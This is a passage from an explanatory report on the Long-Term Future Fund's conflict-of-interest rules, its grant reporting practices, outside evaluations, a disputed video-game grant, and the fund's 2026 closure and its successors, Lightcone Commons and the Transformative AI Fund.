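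This version relied much more on recusal and much less on publishing conflicts than the 2020 draft did. By default, managers would stay out of both the discussion and the vote if they had a romantic relationship, a close friendship or a close working relationship with an applicant, or lived with one. They had to tell the fund chair that they had a conflict, but not the kind of relationship, and nobody had to publish the conflict. A recused manager gave up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could speak freely, but could still answer questions and offer an opinion, as an outside referee would. Vollmer had recommended much the same arrangement to Habryka in 2020.

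The policy addressed Habryka's main worry with an exception. If recusal left the fund unable to evaluate an application, the managers would consider passing it to another good grantmaker. If that was too difficult, EA Funds preferred an evaluation by a conflicted manager to none, provided the chair and the executive director had discussed the case carefully. The policy gave the example of an AI safety researcher who lived with the only person who knew the research area. The exception could also have covered an application on which every manager had a conflict, though the policy did not mention that case. In severe cases, a manager who broke the rules could lose their position, and EA Funds could return the grant money.

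Individual managers still used their own judgement about when to recuse themselves. One grantmaker wrote in 2022 that they had at first recused themselves over even small conflicts. By then they always did so for romantic relationships, very probably for employment or housing ties, and probably for close friendships, but only disclosed other ties. While taking questions with colleagues in September 2023, Linch Zhang said that he had a small conflict with one group and would probably recuse himself if the group applied for a grant.

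Some payout reports did record recusals. In 2020 the fund gave $75,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, and the same amount to AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. Gleave was a graduate student at CHAI and Bergal was a contractor for AI Impacts. According to the fund, each stayed out of the discussion and vote on their own organisation. Habryka, who wrote up the CHAI grant, was openly sceptical about some of the group's research. The fund could therefore approve a grant without the manager who had the closest ties to the applicant, at least when the applicant was an established organisation with published work.

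Fund managers mentioned ties in other write-ups without treating them as conflicts. In the December 2021 payout report, *Long-Term Future Fund*, fund manager Evan Hubinger explained a $250,000 grant to hire a software developer for Philip Thomas, a professor working on safe machine learning. Thomas had little experience hiring and managing engineers, and Hubinger wrote that he had given Thomas some help with this, which made him more hopeful about the grant. If Hubinger began helping before the vote, the 2020 draft would probably have required disclosure, since the project had far more than $10,000 at stake. In the same report, Bergal wrote that her views were not those of her employer, Open Philanthropy, which had recently given the LTFF about $2.6 million.

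### Grants within a social circle

A policy on close ties does little to stop managers from favouring people they know slightly or have heard good things about. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, wrote in a comment on Bergal's 2023 post that managers with little time relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they knew of were much more likely to win grants. By her account, the fund easily found effective altruists and members of the closely related rationalist community to support, but was much less likely to notice promising people outside these groups.

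Kagan left because of her work on the Effective Ventures board after FTX collapsed. She stayed away because she had become sceptical of a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision".

Kagan and Habryka largely agreed that managers relied on personal knowledge of applicants because they lacked time. Habryka concluded that well-connected managers should usually keep their votes, while Kagan wanted managers who had the time to assess strangers. Neither gave figures comparing how known and unknown applicants fared, or how their projects turned out.

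EA Funds chose its managers partly for their connections. Jonas_ and SamDeere explained that it invited candidates privately for the appointments announced in 2021 because it believed that managers with large networks did substantially better. Candidates recommended directly to EA Funds did better on anonymised work tests than those suggested by other candidates or community members. This is some evidence for private recruitment, but without an open call EA Funds could not learn how complete outsiders would have done.

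Another critic, who was sceptical of the LTFF's focus on the long term, wrote that EA Funds lacked the infrastructure to prevent such conflicts of interest. The critic thought this mattered less at the animal welfare and global health funds, where stronger evidence made it harder to justify funding friends. Someone replying for the LTFF found the complaint too general and asked for examples of pandemic-related grants that the fund should not have made. The critic answered in a private message.

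## Public reporting, outside review and the 2026 closure

Outsiders could check complaints about favouritism only against what the LTFF published. Applicants can learn how managers vote from a funder's published procedure, and a list of grants shows where the money went. Readers can judge whether the managers chose well only if the funder also publishes their reasons.

In late 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) described its procedure in a new document, which it presented as a way to improve transparency. The fund listed most of its grants but not its rejections, and it explained a smaller share of its grants over the years.

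### From long write-ups to a database

In April 2019, the manager most excited about a grant normally wrote the public explanation, according to the fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). That manager usually knew the case well, but donors were reading a supporter's argument and might never learn that other managers had doubts.

When the fund moved to rolling applications in June 2021, EA Funds told applicants that it could make anonymous grants without public reporting. The write-ups of grants were also getting shorter. In its *December 2021* payout report, EA Funds attributed this to more grants and limited manager time, and expected to give most future grants a single sentence.

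Bergal then stopped requiring detailed reports, and the fund relied on a public database of grants. Bergal (2023) explained in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She had hoped they would publish explanations on their own initiative, but in hindsight thought it obvious that they wouldn't without her encouragement. She also stopped requiring every grantee to accept a public report, and believed this had given the fund access to better grants.

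She saw this as a choice between "contributing to the epistemic commons" and making more good grants, and she had always cared more about the grants. Her argument has some force, given the workload. The fund made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, and if each write-up had taken an hour, a manager working five hours a week would have needed the whole year to write them.

Bergal accepted that others could reasonably disagree, and several people had told her they were disappointed. Without published reasons, donors cannot tell whether the managers thought a risky grant through or barely examined it. Applicants also lose a way to learn what the managers value, which mattered more here because the fund rarely gave feedback.

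Some grants were left out of public reports at the grantees' request. Bergal reported 52 such grantees for January 2022 to April 2023, accounting for $1.41 million, or 11% of the funding recommended. For the next eleven months, Zhang and colleagues counted 13, who received $529,819, about 8%. Another 25, who received $790,251, were listed anonymously. Outsiders therefore could not see who had received more than a fifth of the money in those eleven months.

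Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants. The fund had meant them for people with sensitive personal reasons, or for research that could be dangerous to publicise. He suspected that some grantees now asked for anonymity just because a public funding source can be annoying. He found this understandable in individual cases but thought the anonymity made it harder for everyone to know what was going on. At least one colleague disagreed.

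In the same payout report, Zhang explained a grant without naming the grantee. It was a $17,000 top-up for someone studying the security of new biotechnology, and Zhang admitted that he had relied on outside advisers more than he would have liked. Only six of the report's 141 grants, including this one, were explained at length. Zhang wrote all six accounts, and the PIs reviewed them. He warned that these grants were probably not typical.

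Another of the six, a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, had divided the managers. The non-profit maintains websites and other infrastructure for people interested in AI safety. The PI strongly supported the grant, but two other managers who examined it in detail were not convinced it met the threshold. Some managers worried that the group had spread itself too thinly over about 15 projects, and that newcomers might think less of the field after seeing the group's work.

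The grant passed the vote. Zhang explained that the fund leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral. He did not give the scores, but a 5 from the PI and a 2 from each colleague would have averaged 3.0, just above the highest threshold the fund published. His account includes much more about how the managers decided than the database could show.

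### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can encourages people to give more and advises them where to donate. In 2023 it examined six charity evaluators and grantmakers, including the LTFF, to see whether it could rely on their judgement for that advice.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) describes how its researchers evaluated each organisation. They started from a general list of questions and asked the organisation for information. They then identified the questions most likely to settle whether they should rely on it, and invited the organisation to comment on them. Finally, they investigated those questions until they thought they could justify a decision. This took about 10 researcher-days per organisation, or two people for a week, with much of that time spent on planning and correspondence.

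The researchers concluded that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a "good basic process" for choosing among them. They recommended it to donors, partly because it could use much more money and partly because they knew of no clearly better option for reducing global catastrophic risks. They also said the fund should reply to applicants faster and improve the "quantity, diversity, and quality of its recorded grant reasoning". They attributed both problems mainly to the growth in applications.

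Townsend (2023) is a companion report on a similar fund at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* found less room for improvement in Longview's process than in the LTFF's. Longview made fewer and larger grants, so its staff could spend more time on each. They ranked grants against one another and had no fixed threshold, which Townsend came to think might be right for so few grants. The LTFF published less information, but what it published was more even-handed. Giving What We Can had itself written Longview's public reports, and Townsend accepted much of the blame for their one-sidedness.

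Townsend did not think a better process proved that Longview's grants were more cost-effective. Giving What We Can found no clear reason to give an extra dollar to one fund over the other, and split the money in its own catastrophic risk fund equally between them.

The evaluation of the LTFF had serious limits. Giving What We Can and EA Funds belonged to the same parent charity, Effective Ventures, at the time. The researchers lacked expertise in the field. They also had limited access to information, partly because the LTFF had not set itself up for outside evaluation. Townsend noted that even experts on catastrophic risk often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm.

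A review like this can show whether managers had a sensible procedure and whether an outsider can follow their reasoning. It provides much less evidence about whether the grants worked, and almost none about good applications that the fund wrongly turned down. Townsend saw just one of the applications that Longview had considered thoroughly and then rejected.

One reader assumed from Giving What We Can's recommendations that the LTFF's evaluations were comparable to those of GiveWell, which estimates the cost-effectiveness of global health charities. A former researcher who had worked on the LTFF report replied that the recommendations were for donors who already held a particular worldview, and that someone very worried about AI might prefer the LTFF even if its evaluations were weaker than GiveWell's. The reader suggested labelling the riskier options, but the researcher feared that warnings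 could make them look worse than they were.

An earlier outside review had instead looked at the results of about two dozen LTFF grants. Its author kept the verdicts on individual grantees private. Many grantees had little presence online, so a quick search could not show whether they had produced nothing or had just not posted their work. One reader was at first disappointed by a success rate of 30–40% but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. Another's first reaction was that the LTFF had been too cautious.

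### The video game grant

In 2024, a critic on the EA Forum searched the grants database and looked for results from the grants. The main example was $100,000 that the fund approved in July 2022 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Nearly two years later, the critic could find no sign of the game. The critic argued that donors expected analysis comparable to GiveWell's and were not getting it.

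The manager who had investigated the application replied that they probably wouldn't make the grant again. They explained that they had approved it when money was abundant and good projects were hard to find, and that most early-stage ventures fail. But they pleaded with donors not to expect GiveWell's rigour from anyone funding work on the long-term future, because "such analysis does not exist". The manager said anyone who wanted that rigour should support global health charities instead of the LTFF.

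A second manager doubted that educational games were a good idea at all. A game about an AI that makes paperclips had attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days, but this manager knew of nobody who had gone to work on AI safety because of it. The first manager knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through the game and guessed that the game had been worth well over $100,000.

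Other commenters asked how the fund followed up its grants. A staff member said grantees submitted progress reports every six months, but the fund had not paid this grant in stages. Tying payments to agreed results could double the time needed to evaluate an application. The staff member was also reluctant to reclaim money for poor progress unless both sides had agreed in advance what that meant. They believed the company had put in the hours it had promised.

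Donors may want to know what became of such a project even if they accept that nobody can measure its value precisely. One of the managers agreed and said that public reviews of past grants would be among their top priorities if they had more time. A commenter suggested spending 2% of the fund's money on outside evaluation, which would have been about $180,000 based on the fund's spending in the year to March 2023.

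### Why the managers closed the fund

Parikh announced the closure on 11 August 2026, the day EA Funds launched a successor called the Transformative AI Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he explained that he and the other managers wanted to step back and that donors had trusted them in particular. He thought the LTFF's track record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement", so if EA Funds had given its name and procedures to a new team, that team would have inherited a reputation it had not earned.

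The fund had also become less necessary. When it began in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety, but by 2026 several funders had large programmes for research, career changes and policy work. Parikh wanted funders to become better at noticing neglected ideas and acting on them, and he still thought part-time managers were better placed to do this. He did not think the field's greatest need was more hours of evaluation.

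Those managers had other projects that seemed more valuable to them. Parikh was also tired of the legal and reputational risks that his favourite grants created for CEA. He considered CEA's caution reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it. He expected the new fund to make the same kinds of grants, and said EA Funds and CEA were trying to make such grants easier to process.

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. The managers set aside up to three-quarters, roughly $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. They kept the final say over that money. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, was a seed grant for the Transformative AI Fund so it could start work before raising its own money.

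Habryka runs the organisation behind Lightcone Commons. The organisation waived its 5% fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader welcomed this but pointed out that fees were a small part of the problem, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

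### Lightcone Commons and the S-Process

Lightcone Commons uses the S-Process, a method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, describes how it works:

1. Each evaluator decides the order in which they would spend money. They might fund their favourite project until an extra dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for their second choice, then fund both, and so on.
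2. Evaluators debate the projects and can revise their orders. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they voted on which topics to discuss first.
3. Each funder makes a similar list of evaluators, saying how much money to entrust to each. Funders can also choose projects themselves.
4. The software combines the lists and budgets into proposed grants. Funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets.
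5. If one funder changes their allocation, the others can respond. The round ends when every funder approves their own grants, and they then have two months to pay.

Suppose a funder with $3 million is willing to give a project at most $100,000, and another with $1 million is willing to give it at most $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

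This differs most from the LTFF's rule when evaluators disagree. At the LTFF, one very low score could block an application that two managers strongly supported. On Lightcone Commons, the two supporters can fund the project with whatever money funders have entrusted to them. The third evaluator can argue against it but cannot lower its total. The method also produces an amount for each project, while the LTFF's average decided only whether an application passed.

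The S-Process resembles the LTFF's 2019 experiment with letting each manager direct part of the budget, except that nobody on Lightcone Commons can block another funder's choice, as colleagues could in 2019. The lack of a veto protects unusual ideas, but it also means that a project most evaluators consider harmful can still win a grant if one well-funded evaluator likes it.

Evaluators also have unequal influence, depending on how much money funders entrust to them. They normally earn 2% of the money given on their recommendation, which rewards them for gaining funders' trust but might also tempt them to recommend what funders already like.

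The platform planned a round every three months. For projects that cannot wait, a funder can give selected people a budget to spend immediately. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back to that person's budget.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The LTFF planned to contribute about $2 million to Tallinn's $10 million, so it would pay a fifth as much as Tallinn for any project they both wanted to fund. Applications closed on 23 August 2026. By November, the funders had settled the grants and the platform had published a report on the round, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*.

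### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund, by contrast, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and EA Funds planned to hire a second full-time grantmaker. EA Funds credited the Animal Welfare Fund's recent success mainly to a full-time head who had hired a strong team. Parikh agreed to advise the new fund despite his doubts about full-time grantmaking.

Like the LTFF in its later years, the fund makes small grants for work on AI and accepts applications at any time. Grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The launch announcement covers the fund's scope, staff and reporting plans but gives no scoring system or funding threshold.

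The fund promised to report more than the LTFF had in its later years. It would publish quarterly reports with figures on its grants and explanations of a representative selection. It would leave a grant out of the public database only if both the fund and the grantee concluded that the work needed privacy, and would still count that grant in the totals. EA Funds promised the first report before the end of 2026 and asked people to judge the fund by its reports, not its launch announcement.

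Giving What We Can decided that donors could not use its evaluation of the LTFF to judge whether to trust the new fund, because the team and scope had changed. It said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that EA Funds had agreed to a new evaluation in early 2027, when there should be some grants to examine.
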